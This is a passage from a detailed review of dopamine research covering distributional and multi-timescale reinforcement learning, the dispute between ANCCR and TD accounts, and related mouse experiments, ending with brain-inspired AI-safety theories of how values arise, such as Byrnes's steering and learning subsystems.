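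In 39 of the 40 mouse neurons, Schütt and colleagues also found two patterns that distributional learning doesn't predict without modification. Neurons with higher reversal points had higher maximum rates and more gradual curves. Recordings from two monkeys also support the theory. Some pictures signalled a reward of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 ml with equal probability, and others signalled the same amounts but with 0.4 ml on 11 out of 15 trials. The average was the same for both, but 31 of 40 neurons responded more steeply to differences in amount when most rewards were 0.4 ml, as expected of an efficient code.

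The two theories don't exclude each other. Schütt and colleagues show that neurons can learn an efficient code by a rule that closely resembles distributional learning, with additional rules for the slope and the maximum rate. But an efficient report of the last drink doesn't require the animal to store a distribution of future drinks. (Two further theories, the Laplace code and normalized reinforcement learning, also explain the relationship by where the resting rate falls on the curve.)

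Measuring how predictions change during learning would help separate these accounts. If a neuron is optimistic because of its learning rates, its prediction should rise quickly after good outcomes and fall slowly after bad ones. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports what it describes as the first test of this kind. Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of monkeys, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, differed consistently in how fast they learned from positive and negative errors. This supports distributional learning in the brain, but it doesn't settle what dopamine neurons do, because the neurons tested were cortical.

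Dabney and colleagues proposed a more direct experiment that would activate only the optimistic dopamine neurons during learning. If those neurons train optimistic predictions, the animal should come to expect a different distribution of rewards and become more or less willing to gamble. There would be no reason to expect these changes if the neurons only encoded rewards efficiently.

### A spread stored in the striatum

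If the brain learns a distribution of rewards, some circuit must represent it before the reward arrives. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, looked for such a circuit in the striatum. Thirsty mice smelled six odours. Two predicted no water, two predicted 4 microlitres, and two predicted either 2 or 6 microlitres with equal chance. The last four odours had the same average reward, and the mice licked about equally for all of them. Their faces, pupils and running did not reliably differ among these four odours either.

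According to a 2024 preprint, Lowet and colleagues recorded 13,997 striatal neurons in 12 mice. In the last second before the water, activity was more similar for two odours with the same reward distribution than for a fixed and a variable odour. A program trained to separate one fixed odour from one variable odour could also separate the other pair, so the neurons carried information about variability and not just about individual smells. The signal was strongest in the outer part of the nucleus accumbens. It was a property of the population, and fewer single neurons tracked variability than the researchers would have expected from the neurons' responses to the individual odours.

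Before training, Lowet and colleagues destroyed dopamine fibres on one side of the ventral striatum in five of the mice. Activity on that side later distinguished less well between odours that predicted fixed and variable rewards, but it still separated rewarded from unrewarded odours normally. This is good evidence that learning about variability depends on dopamine. It is less clear why activity still reflected the average reward. Some dopamine neurons may have escaped damage, the intact side of the brain may have supplied the information, or, as they suggest, dopamine may not be needed to learn the average.

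Their model gives different jobs to the two main types of striatal neuron. Connections onto D1 neurons strengthen mostly after positive errors, and connections onto D2 neurons strengthen mostly after negative errors. D1 neurons should then hold optimistic predictions and D2 neurons pessimistic ones. With ratios of 0.8 and 0.2, the predictions would be:

| Odour | Optimistic prediction | Pessimistic prediction |
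|---|---|---|
| No water | 0 | 0 |
| Always 4 microlitres | 4 | 4 |
| 2 or 6 microlitres | 5.2 | 2.8 |

The variable odour is further from "no water" than the fixed odour is among the optimistic predictions, but closer among the pessimistic ones. Lowet and colleagues found this reversal when they imaged D1 and D2 neurons separately, with 945 D1 neurons in four mice and 1,106 D2 neurons in four others. (D2 neurons fire less when they predict more reward, but that doesn't affect the distances.) In other mice, they used light to switch D1 or D2 neurons on or off while the mice waited for water. The changes in licking matched this model, and a very similar one that uses quantiles, better than the other distributional codes they tried.

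A more recent recording fits this model's prediction that D1 neurons learn about rewarded cues faster than D2 neurons do. Daw, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning dynamically regulates stimulus discrimination of ventral striatal D1 receptor expressing neurons*, found that as mice learned within one session which cue brought reward, D1 neurons distinguished the cues better in step with the mice's behaviour, while D2 neurons changed only modestly. The experiment compared rewarded with unrewarded cues, so it didn't test whether either type of neuron stores variability.

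Lowet and colleagues' three distributions also leave open how much detail the striatum stores, because the average and spread are enough to tell them apart. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* describes an earlier model in which the D1 and D2 pathways together learn only those two numbers. To test whether the striatum stores more, researchers would need distributions with the same average and spread but different shapes, such as one with frequent small losses and a rare large win and another with frequent small wins and a rare large loss.

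### One shared error can teach a spread

The striatum could learn about reward variability even if dopamine neurons were all alike. In *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, Kato and Morita (2025) simulated a learner whose D1 and D2 predictions add up to the total value. A single error in that total updates both predictions. The D1 prediction changes by 0.15 times a positive error and 0.05 times a negative one, and these multipliers are reversed for the D2 prediction.

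Suppose the reward is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance and the total prediction is 1. The errors are then −0.5 and +0.5. After one of each, the D1 prediction has gained 0.075 and lost 0.025, a net rise of 0.05, while the D2 prediction has fallen by 0.05. The total stays near 1, but the gap between the D1 and D2 predictions keeps growing. If the reward is always 1, there are no errors and the gap doesn't change. In the simulation, learned values also fade slightly over time, so the gap eventually stops growing, and it ends up wider for more variable rewards.

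So the striatum could store variability without receiving a variety of errors. Evidence for varied errors has to come from the dopamine recordings, where different reversal points are hard to explain with one error. Kato and Morita also simulated a learner with separate D1 and D2 errors, and they suggest that different parts of the striatum may use different methods.

Separate errors would also need suitable wiring. An optimistic dopamine neuron has to correct optimistic predictions and receive those same predictions as input. Dabney and colleagues found in simulations that the connections can be fairly imprecise. But if every prediction reaches every dopamine neuron equally, all the predictions become the same and the system becomes an ordinary TD learner. Feature-specific errors have the same problem when they mix completely.

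Unpublished mouse data from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory provide some evidence for part of such a loop. The Transmitter reports that in these data, VTA dopamine neurons calculated the error from input that began in D1 neurons. The laboratory also took part in the Dabney and Lowet studies. Lowet and colleagues suggest that D2 neurons form their own loop with other dopamine neurons through the ventral pallidum, a structure beneath the striatum. They leave the question of whether these loops are separate to future anatomical work.

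### When the reward will come

Dopamine neurons may also differ in how far ahead they look, which γ sets in the TD equation. With one γ, the value of a cue mixes up how large a reward is and how soon it will come. Two values of γ can separate them, as in this example with γ measured per second:

| Reward | Value with γ = 0.5 | Value with γ = 0.9 | First value divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
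| 1 drop after 1 second | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| 4 drops after 3 seconds | 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.17 |
| 4 drops after 1 second | 2 | 3.6 | 0.56 |

The first column of values is the same for a small early reward and a large late one, but the last column depends only on the delay. With enough different values of γ, a learner can calculate how much reward to expect at each future moment.

In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) trained eight mice with four odours that signalled water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. They recorded 78 identified dopamine neurons in the VTA and analysed the 50 that met their criteria, such as a strong enough response to the odours. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while in others the response fell gradually as the delay grew. The estimated discount factor, γ, averaged 0.56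 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The researchers could use these differences between neurons to estimate the delay that each odour signalled. Their estimates were better than those from a model with a single γ for the three longer delays, but not for the shortest.

They also recorded 90 neurons in 13 mice that moved along a virtual corridor toward water. Activity rose steadily during the approach in some neurons and fell in others. Different values of γ can explain this even if all the neurons signal the same kind of error. Suppose value rises by 25% at each step, starting with a rise from 1 to 1.25. A neuron with a γ of 0.8 has an error of 0.8 × 1.25 − 1 = 0. With a γ of 0.9 the error is 0.125, and with 0.6 it is −0.25. As value keeps growing, the positive error gets larger and the negative one more negative.

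Masset and colleagues recorded 43 neurons in both tasks, and a neuron's γ in one task correlated with its γ in the other (0.45). Each neuron therefore seems to keep roughly the same time horizon when the task changes. How the mouse uses these horizons is less clear. The researchers found no relationship between a neuron's γ and how the mouse's licking changed with delay. The corridor recordings also fit two models about equally well. In one, all the neurons help train a single set of values, and in the other, each trains its own set.

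A mixture of horizons would help to explain why people and animals lose interest quickly when an immediate reward is delayed, but more slowly when an already distant reward is delayed further. A single γ can't produce this pattern, because it reduces a reward's value by the same fraction for every second of delay. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, showed that a group of learners with different values of γ can. If we average the values from two learners, one with a γ of 0.5 and the other with a γ of 0.9, a reward loses 30 percent of its value in the first second of delay but only about 10 percent of its remaining value in the tenth.

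Time horizons also differ between regions. In 2024 Ali Mohebi and colleagues reported that in rats, dopamine reflected rewards over the longest period in the ventral striatum, a shorter period in the dorsomedial striatum, and the shortest in the dorsolateral striatum. Kato and Morita propose that some regional differences in the shape of dopamine signals arise instead because learned values fade faster in some parts of the striatum than in others.

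### A joint map of size and delay

An animal sometimes needs to know which reward sizes go with which delays. Suppose one cue means either a large drink soon or a small drink late, and another means either a small drink soon or a large drink late. Both cues offer the same sizes and delays, but in different combinations. A very thirsty mouse in a hurry should prefer the first cue.

Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, argue that dopamine neurons carry information about combinations of reward size and delay. Their model, also described in Sousa's doctoral thesis (2024), learns how likely each combination is. If neurons differ in both optimism and time horizon, their responses to a cue can together form a two-dimensional map of the rewards it predicts. The Champalimaud Foundation (2025), where the researchers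 worked, says they wanted to find out whether prediction errors were richer than earlier studies had suggested.

Sousa and colleagues' sample is small, with 43 identified neurons from six mice, 29 of them from just two animals. Five neurons had an estimated γ significantly above 1, which would mean they weighted late rewards more heavily than early ones. The researchers think this may be because some of these neurons were never tested with an immediate reward. The estimates looked normal once the researchers filled in a substitute value.

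They also tested whether the neurons' horizons adapt to the task. γ fell when they removed the longest delay, as if the horizon had shortened (p = 0.04), but did not clearly rise when they removed the shortest delay (p = 0.3). This is weak evidence for adaptation. It is compatible with Masset and colleagues' finding, because neurons could keep their order from shortest to longest horizon while the whole group shifts with the task.

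### Many errors about one reward

Different reversal points and time horizons count against a strict single broadcast error, but not against a single reward currency. In the learning models that explain them, the neurons differ in a+, a− or γ, but every equation uses the same r. With a cue for food worth 10 or nothing, the three predictions in the first table would reach 2, 5 and 8, and they would reach the same values with a cue for water worth 10 or nothing. No matter how many such neurons a brain has, it couldn't work out from their errors which need the reward will meet, though it could from the separate errors in the *Reward Bases* model.

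Differences in optimism between neurons can't explain the threat signals in the tail of the striatum either. An unexpected air puff is worse than every neuron's prediction, so the errors should all be negative and differ only in size, but dopamine in the tail rises.

If an animal chooses differently when it is hungry, that is not enough to show that its brain keeps several reward currencies, because a range of predictions in one currency could also produce the change. Dabney and colleagues give the example of a rat that will starve unless it gets enough cheese. If it needs 8 pieces, it should choose an even chance of 10 over a guaranteed 5. A well-fed rat might prefer the guaranteed 5. A rat that has learned a range of predictions could switch by giving more weight to the optimistic ones when it is hungry, without learning anything new or keeping a separate value for each kind of food.

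The experiments that found optimistic and pessimistic neurons in mice used only water, so they could not have revealed a separate error for food. A direct test would be to record the same neurons while a hungry and thirsty mouse gets unpredictable amounts of food and water. Dabney and colleagues predict that neurons keep the same order of optimism across tasks. If neurons that are optimistic about water are also optimistic about food, and each neuron signals the same error for an unexpectedly good portion of either, a single reward scale could explain their responses. If some neurons switch from reduced to increased firing at different amounts of water but hardly respond to food, the brain would have many errors within each of several currencies.

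## The dispute over whether dopamine signals reward prediction errors, since 2022

The theories of optimistic neurons, feature errors and separate reward errors all assume that dopamine carries some kind of prediction error. Several groups now reject that assumption, even for the nucleus accumbens, where the evidence for reward prediction errors is strongest. They agree that dopamine affects learning but disagree about what a burst of it does.

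| Account | What a burst of dopamine signals | What an extra burst at a reward should do |
|---|---|---|
| TD learning | Things are going better than expected | Raise the value of whatever came before |
| ANCCR | This event matters enough to look for its cause | Strengthen the link to whatever usually precedes it |
| Policy learning | How much to learn from this trial | Enlarge the change in behaviour that the trial would have caused anyway |
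| Salience | How strongly the animal perceives the event | Speed up learning about the event, whether it is good or bad |

### Looking back for a cause

A TD learner predicts forward from a cue to the reward that may follow. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed that animals mostly look backward, searching their memory for what came before an important event. They call their model ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), short for adjusted net contingency for causal relations.

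Suppose a light comes on 10 times in an hour and juice always follows. Juice also arrives another 10 times without the light. Looking forward, the light predicts juice perfectly. Looking back, the light came before only half of the juice. An animal that has learned the backward figure can work out the forward one with Bayes' rule:

p(juice | light) = p(light | juice) × (rate of juice / rate of light) = 0.5 × (20 / 10) = 1

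ANCCR corrects both figures for chance and combines them into an estimate of whether the light causes the juice. In the model, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. Some events, such as tasting sugar, matter from the start, and others come to matter because they lead to events that already matter.

Because ANCCR also reproduces blocking and many other classic results, Jeong and colleagues designed 11 tests for which the two theories predict different results. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. If a drop is worth 1, the TD error for the first drop is 1. As the mouse learns that sugar comes often in this place, the moment before each drop gains a value of, say, 0.2, and the error falls to 0.8. Under ANCCR, the dopamine response depends on a learned average rate of sugar, which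 starts near zero, so it should grow and then level off.

The dopamine response to sugar in the core of the nucleus accumbens grew with experience in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so Jeong and colleagues argue that the mice did not have to learn that sugar was good. This rules out the simplest temporal-difference (TD) model. But the licking shows that the mice wanted the sugar, not how large a reward their dopamine circuits registered. If that registered reward, r, grew with experience, a TD error would grow too.

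Several other results were also awkward for standard TD models:

- Mice learned that sugar came 3 seconds after a tone, and then the researchers lengthened the delay to 9 seconds. The mice adjusted their licking, but the dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly, although a more distant reward should be worth less.
- When the tone no longer brought sugar, the mice stopped licking at it while their dopamine neurons kept responding.
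- Other mice learned that one cue led to a second cue and then to sugar. The researchers suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the sugar arrived, which should have stopped a TD learner from valuing the first cue. Every mouse still learned the task and developed a dopamine response to the first cue.

Jeong and colleagues also looked for a dopamine burst that moves gradually back from the reward to the cue during learning, as a TD error should, but did not find one. Another group reported such a shift in mice that year. Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology explains that the shift is hard to see in well-trained animals because they treat any new odour as a possible sign of reward. The two groups still disagree about whether the shift is a general feature of learning.

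### Dopamine as a learning rate

An animal can also learn what to do without learning what anything is worth, as the actor does in an actor-critic algorithm. This is called policy learning, and Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) built a model of it in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*. In the model, a performance error after each trial determines whether a habit grows stronger or weaker, and dopamine determines by how much.

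Nine untrained mice learned that a tone meant sweetened water. The performance error was the difference between how quickly a mouse collected the water and how quickly it should have expected to. Mice with the largest dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials were the slowest to collect it at the end of training (r = 0.81 between response size and delay). This is hard to explain if a larger dopamine burst produces a larger improvement in performance. In the policy model, mice that react strongly to the water itself learn less about preparing for it.

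A second experiment tested whether dopamine sets the learning rate or signals a reward error. When a mouse is already licking before the water comes, it can hardly do better, so its performance error tends to be negative. When it has not licked, it has room to improve, and the error tends to be positive. If the error on a licking trial is −0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the tendency to lick falls by 0.02, and doubling the learning rate makes it fall by 0.04. An extra burst of dopamine on such a trial should therefore reduce licking if dopamine sets the learning rate. If the burst signals a positive reward error, it should make the mouse more likely to repeat the licking that came just before it.

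Coddington and colleagues roughly doubled the natural dopamine response to water. They did this in five mice on trials with early licking, and in six others on trials without it. The first group ended up licking less during the tone than the second, as the learning-rate account predicts.

Stronger stimulation had the opposite effect. Four more mice received longer, brighter pulses on licking trials, and they licked more. A flash of light also came to trigger dopamine after the researchers paired it with strong stimulation, but not after they paired it with stimulation about as large as a natural reward response. These results seriously challenge earlier causal evidence, because dopamine at unnatural levels may cause learning in a way that natural bursts do not. Steinberg and colleagues, for example, stimulated dopamine neurons for a full second at each reward. However, the groups were small,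 and the distinction depends on how closely the weaker stimulation resembled a natural burst.

### Dopamine as salience

Kutlu and colleagues proposed in 2021 that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core follows perceived salience, or how strongly an event strikes the animal. If so, dopamine would rise for a foot shock as well as for sugar. Kutlu and colleagues (2022) later found that new but neutral stimuli also raised dopamine in mice, and that the response faded as the mice got used to them.

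Animals are slower to learn that a cue predicts something if they have already learned that it predicts nothing, an effect called latent inhibition. In the mice, dopamine responses to the neutral cue tracked this effect trial by trial. The researchers used light to raise or lower these responses while the mice were getting used to the cue, and this changed how well the mice later learned about it. This is good evidence that dopamine affects learning about an event before the event has any value.

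Salience explains a rise in dopamine more easily than a fall. When a mouse expects water and none comes, dopamine in the accumbens dips, even though the surprise might well catch the mouse's attention. The TD error is negative in this case, which matches the dip, but a salience account needs an extra explanation.

### Ramps

Since 2013, researchers have also seen dopamine climb steadily as an animal approaches a reward. These ramps look more like a value signal than an error signal, because an animal on a familiar route to an expected reward meets nothing unexpected. In *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023), rats foraged in a changing maze. Dopamine rose in proportion to the value of each location on the way to a reward port, while brief pulses at the reward followed the prediction error. New paths through the maze also produced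 pulses.

TD errors can ramp up if value rises faster and faster toward the goal, as in the virtual corridor that Masset and colleagues used. To test whether dopamine tracks value or changes in value, researchers moved mice abruptly through a virtual environment. If the values along a track are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and a mouse jumps from the second position to the fourth, a value signal should step from 2 to 8 and stay there until the mouse moves again. A TD error should instead spike at the jump and then fall back.

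*Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay in The Transmitter by the group that ran the experiment, reports brief rises in accumbens dopamine after forward jumps and brief falls after backward ones. It argues that ANCCR, Jeong and colleagues' model, doesn't naturally produce these responses. Jeong and colleagues had said their model explains the ramp experiments, but according to the essay, the output of their code doesn't match the recordings.

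*Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports that mice show ramps only when the gap between trials is short compared with the trials themselves. A theory therefore has to explain when ramps disappear as well as why they rise. The signal may also differ between neighbouring regions. In a conference abstract, de Jong, Liang and Lammel describe earlier work in which neurons projecting to the medial accumbens carried the ramp, while those projecting to the lateral accumbens followed the ramp's rate of change. If so, the accumbens receives both a value-like signal and an error-like signal.

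Gershman and colleagues argue that a more general form of prediction error can explain three findings raised against the theory: dopamine can rise gradually, it responds to sights and movements, and it influences which action an animal selects. Their version no longer treats dopamine as signalling a single error about reward, as the original theory did. They also accept that other findings seem to need a fundamentally different explanation.

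### When rewards come without the cue

The most direct dispute between TD learning and ANCCR is about contingency, which is how much a cue changes the chance of reward. If animals learn that an odour predicts water, and water then often comes without the odour too, they respond less to the odour, even though water still follows it as often as before.

Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, weakened the link between one cue and its particular reward in rats. They found that ANCCR could account for the dopamine responses and suggested that standard TD models could not.

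In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) first taught thirty mice that odour A brought water 75 percent of the time. Some mice then got extra water without warning, while others got the same extra amount after a new odour, C. In both groups, odour A now came before only half of the water rewards. If the mice relied on this backward-looking proportion, both groups should have lost interest in A equally.

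Instead, licking at odour A fell only in the mice that got water without warning. Their dopamine response to A also fell sharply, while the other group's fell much less. The recordings came from eight mice in the first group and five in the second. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of settings for ANCCR, and none reproduced this difference.

TD learning can explain it through the value of the time before the odour. When water may arrive at any moment, waiting is valuable in itself. When water always follows an odour by a few seconds, waiting is less valuable, because the reward is further away. With illustrative numbers and no discounting between the last moment of waiting and the odour, the errors would be:

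| Extra water | Value while waiting | Value once odour A arrives | Error at odour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Without warning | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| After odour C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Qian and colleagues found that this kind of model also fitted the results from Garr and colleagues. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, from January 2026, suggests a possible defence of ANCCR, which is that mice may treat odours A and C as partly the same cue. When C precedes the extra water, every drop still follows "an odour", which would protect the association with A. This is plausible, but it adds an assumption to the original model about what the mouse counts as the same event.

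### The time between rewards

ANCCR also makes the surprising prediction that animals need fewer pairings of a cue and a reward to learn when the rewards are further apart. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained mice by pairing a tone with sugar water, about once a minute for one group and about once every ten minutes for the other. The first group needed 94 pairings on average before they began licking at the tone, and the second needed only 8.8. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 and 3.6 pairings, respectively. Both groups took about the same total time to learn, so the extra pairings did not seem to speed up learning.

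In ANCCR, the animal updates the backward link only when a reward arrives, but it tracks the overall rates of cues and rewards continuously. For both to cover the same period, it must learn more from each reward when rewards are rare. If it averages over an hour, each reward should count for about a sixtieth when there are 60 rewards and about a sixth when there are 6.

The rule held for gaps from 30 seconds to 10 minutes. With an hour between rewards, mice learned after 3.6 pairings, more than the 1.3 the rule predicts. In another group, the tone came once a minute but was followed by sugar only half the time. These mice learned after 45 rewards, about half as many as the mice that got sugar after every tone. Extra time in the apparatus and fewer pairings per day did not explain the effect.

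A standard TD model could not reproduce these results, even when it assigned value to the time between trials. When Burke and colleagues gave the TD model a learning rate that grew with the gap between rewards, it fitted the behaviour nearly as well as ANCCR did, but it did not correctly predict the size of the later dopamine responses. These results are a strong reason to revise standard TD models, but weaker evidence against the idea that dopamine signals prediction errors, because the learning rate is a free parameter in the TD equation.

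Burke and colleagues also found that dopamine dips developed later than a standard TD model predicts. In mice that got sugar on half the trials, dopamine began to respond to the tone after 25 trials without sugar, but began to dip when the sugar was missing only after 107. In the standard model, the same prediction causes both responses, so they should develop together. A TD learner that learns that sugar is coming before it learns when could account for the delay.

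### Can the theory fit anything?

Vijay Namboodiri, who leads the group behind ANCCR, warned in The Transmitter that the error theory "could literally fit everything". The TD equation does not specify what the animal treats as a state, so a researcher who finds an unexpected response can often add a state, such as "waiting for the next trial", to make the equation fit again. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that for this reason they cannot rule out every possible TD model.

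Joe Paton, at the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme, told the magazine that his group had run the ANCCR tests on TD models and could explain most of the results, in then-unpublished work. On this view, Jeong and colleagues disproved particular versions of the theory but not the whole class. Namboodiri accepted the distinction but replied that an animal cannot use a different algorithm for each paper.

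Qian and colleagues addressed part of this complaint by training small artificial networks, with up to 50 units, to learn the states. The networks received inputs representing the same odours and water that the mice received, and were trained with TD errors alone. They came to represent the waiting period much as the researchers' handmade model did, and they reproduced the dopamine results. This makes the handmade states look less arbitrary, although a brain could not use the same training method.

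ANCCR is flexible too, with 12 adjustable settings. The essay in The Transmitter argues that it needs untested assumptions to explain why dopamine dips more when a likely reward fails to arrive than when an unlikely one does. Better tests target a feature that every version of a theory must share, which for TD learning is the subtraction of one moment's value from the next moment's, whatever the states are.

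### A subtraction in untrained mice

Campbell, Ra and colleagues looked for the circuit that does this subtraction in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, a preprint from October 2025. They first gave five mice an odour followed by light stimulation of dopamine fibres in the lateral accumbens instead of a natural reward, matching the stimulation to the response to a drop of water. Over training, dopamine began to rise at the odour and dip when the stimulation did not come. Both effects were only about 5 percent as large as the response to unexpected water. Coddington and colleagues had found no response to a cue after reward-sized stimulation, perhaps because such a small effect is easy to miss.

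Only the D1 neurons in the lateral accumbens had strengthened their response to the odour. Their activity resembled a value signal, because it grew with training but did not respond to the dopamine itself. Campbell and colleagues then used light to impose a value signal on D1 neurons in mice without any training. If the D1 activity stands for V, there is no reward and γ is 0.9, a TD calculation gives:

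| D1 activity now | D1 activity next | γ × next − now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |

Dopamine followed this pattern. It rose in a burst when the D1 neurons switched on, stayed slightly below its resting level while they remained on, and dipped when they switched off. The burst was unexpected because D1 neurons inhibit the cells they connect to, including dopamine neurons. Stimulation that ramped up or down also produced the responses expected of a TD error. The small negative response during steady stimulation matters because a circuit that measured only change would have produced no response.

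Campbell and colleagues described the circuit as a quick positive response followed by a slower negative one, which together subtract the recent past from the present. The balance between the two responses sets γ, which they estimated at 0.53 per second. This is close to the 0.56 that Masset and colleagues found in trained mice, though Sousa and colleagues estimated about 0.9. To test whether the circuit matters for natural rewards, Campbell and colleagues silenced the lateral accumbens in mice trained with water. Dopamine neurons then responded much more to expected water and less to the odour that predicted it, while their response to unexpected water stayed the same.

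This is strong evidence that one loop between the accumbens and the VTA has a built-in TD calculation, but it doesn't show that all dopamine learning uses that loop. Light replaced the natural reward in the first experiment, so we learn little from the circuit's output about how the brain decides what counts as reward. Nathaniel Daw also raised this question in The Transmitter. Kauê Costa told the magazine that the case would be stronger if stimulating the circuit changed animals' choices. Namboodiri said the findings do not completely rule out ANCCR, which also involves a difference between current and previous values.

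Neither side thinks its account covers all learning. Naoshige Uchida, whose laboratory did the work, said that some reward learning may not depend on TD errors or even on dopamine. In *Vijay Namboodiri and Ali Mohebi on the evolving story of dopamine's role* (Middlebrooks, 2024), Namboodiri makes a similar point about rats that see a lever appear before food. Some go to the lever and others wait by the food port. Both groups have learned that food follows the lever, but drug experiments suggest that some forms of this learning don't need dopamine. He says that no theory, including ANCCR, has resolved this.

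### One signal or many under each account

If TD learning is right about the lateral accumbens, the brain has at least one loop that learns from something close to a reward prediction error. That error need not be broadcast across the brain. The same wiring in another region could subtract successive predictions of threat, in which case the brain would compute several errors by the same method. An important question for future recordings is therefore whether D1 neurons drive dopamine this way elsewhere, such as in the tail of the striatum.

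ANCCR would remove one reason for adding all outcomes into a total. The animal would treat both sugar and shock as events to explain, and would store a separate link between each cue and each outcome. An experiment by Burke and colleagues supports this separation. Mice that got sugar every ten minutes also received chocolate milk in between. If all rewards counted together, the mice should have needed about 27 pairings to learn about the sugar, but they needed only 12. They learned a little more slowly than mice that got no milk, so the two rewards were not completely separate. Still, the dopamine signal could be the same for every outcome, with memory storing which outcome goes with which cue.

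If dopamine sets a learning rate, researchers cannot determine how many errors the brain uses by recording dopamine, because other signals would carry those errors. One burst of dopamine could speed up learning from a single performance error or from a dozen. The salience account would also allow a single signal, but that signal would not be a reward currency because it would not distinguish good events from bad ones.

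More than one account could be correct. Paton suggests that policy learning may explain learning in some parts of the brain, such as the cerebellum, while TD learning operates in the VTA and striatum. If so, the brain's teaching signals would differ in how they affect learning as well as in which outcomes they concern.

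## Theories of AI values that draw on the brain, since 2021

Several AI safety researchers have used this neuroscience to predict what trained AI systems will care about. They disagree about how much evolution had to build in for people to acquire human values, and about whether a learner comes to want reward itself or the things that led to it.

### Three jobs for dopamine

In 2021 Steven Byrnes, a physicist who had moved into AI safety, proposed that dopamine does different jobs in different parts of the brain:

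| Job | What the signal means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reward | The animal is doing better or worse than expected | Deciding whether to eat some cheese now or save it |
| Local reward | One circuit did its own task better or worse than expected | A young bird practising its song |
| Supervised training | One output should have been stronger or weaker | Flinching before a blow |

The first job is the classic reward prediction error. Byrnes thought the hypothalamus and brainstem calculate the reward from pain, sweetness, hunger and probably hundreds of other inputs. The error then trains the parts of the brain that weigh different kinds of things against each other.

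He explained the second job with a scene from *Star Wars*, in which Han Solo fires a ship's guns while Chewbacca steers. If both learn from a single score, Solo will sometimes get a high score for bad shooting because Chewbacca steered well. Such mistakes average out with enough practice, but both learn faster from separate scores. Speed matters more to an animal than to a game-playing program, because the program can die in the game a million times and keep learning.

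The third job is supervised learning, in which the learner finds out what it should have done, not just how well it did. When something hits an animal on the head, the animal should have flinched a moment earlier, and its brainstem can send that correction to the circuit that triggers flinching. Each such output needs its own signal, and Byrnes expected the brain to have dozens to hundreds of these signals.

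In a follow-up, *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies* (2021), Byrnes admitted that the evidence for this third job was indirect in mammals, though it was much clearer in flies. Each output neuron in the fly's mushroom body has more or less its own dopamine signal. One of these neurons triggers an alert reaction. Its dopamine signal weakens the reaction to whatever odour is present, so the fly ends up alert only to new odours. Byrnes thinks flies and mammals may have inherited this arrangement from a common ancestor, but he doesn't rule out that it evolved twice.

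In January 2023 he added a warning to his original 2021 essay, saying it contained important errors. He has since said that nearly everything in it about neuroanatomy was at least partly wrong, and that he no longer remembers why he believed its account of how the brain calculates the prediction in a reward prediction error. He mostly stands by his reasons why a brain might use supervised learning and more than one reward. Those are engineering arguments, which suggest what to look for in the brain but aren't evidence that the brain works that way.

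### A learner with a built-in teacher

Byrnes now divides the brain into two subsystems. He describes them in a series of essays, revised in 2026 and summarised in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume. He argues that its outputs are useless at birth and become useful only through learning. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs inborn reflexes and supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

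On this view, every human motive, including compassion and a sense of justice, comes directly or indirectly from the steering subsystem. One of Byrnes's arguments is that MuZero, a program that learns to play games, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero, and would never start fighting for justice. He also points out that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that drive aggression, and others that drive parenting.

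A difficulty for the theory is that people respond strongly to things evolution could not have anticipated. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone gives the example of the shame he would feel if he made a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. No inborn circuit can recognise a scientist, and the genome can't specify which cortical neurons will come to represent one.

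Byrnes's solution is a set of learned circuits he calls thought assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular response of the steering subsystem, such as crying, fleeing or getting goosebumps. Laughter is an example of how this could work. A baby laughs by reflex when it detects a little danger in an otherwise safe setting, as when someone tickles it. An assessor learns which cortical activity tends to come before the laugh. Years later, a joke produces similar activity, and the assessor's prediction of laughter helps set off the inborn response without the steering subsystem needing a circuit for recognising jokes.

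Marblestone supports this scheme and has argued since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific training signals. A squirrel's cortex and a human's are built in much the same way, yet squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other. Marblestone thinks the difference comes largely from what each species' inborn circuits reward. He says AI researchers have worked out how to build networks and how to make them learn from errors, but have done little work on what should count as an error.

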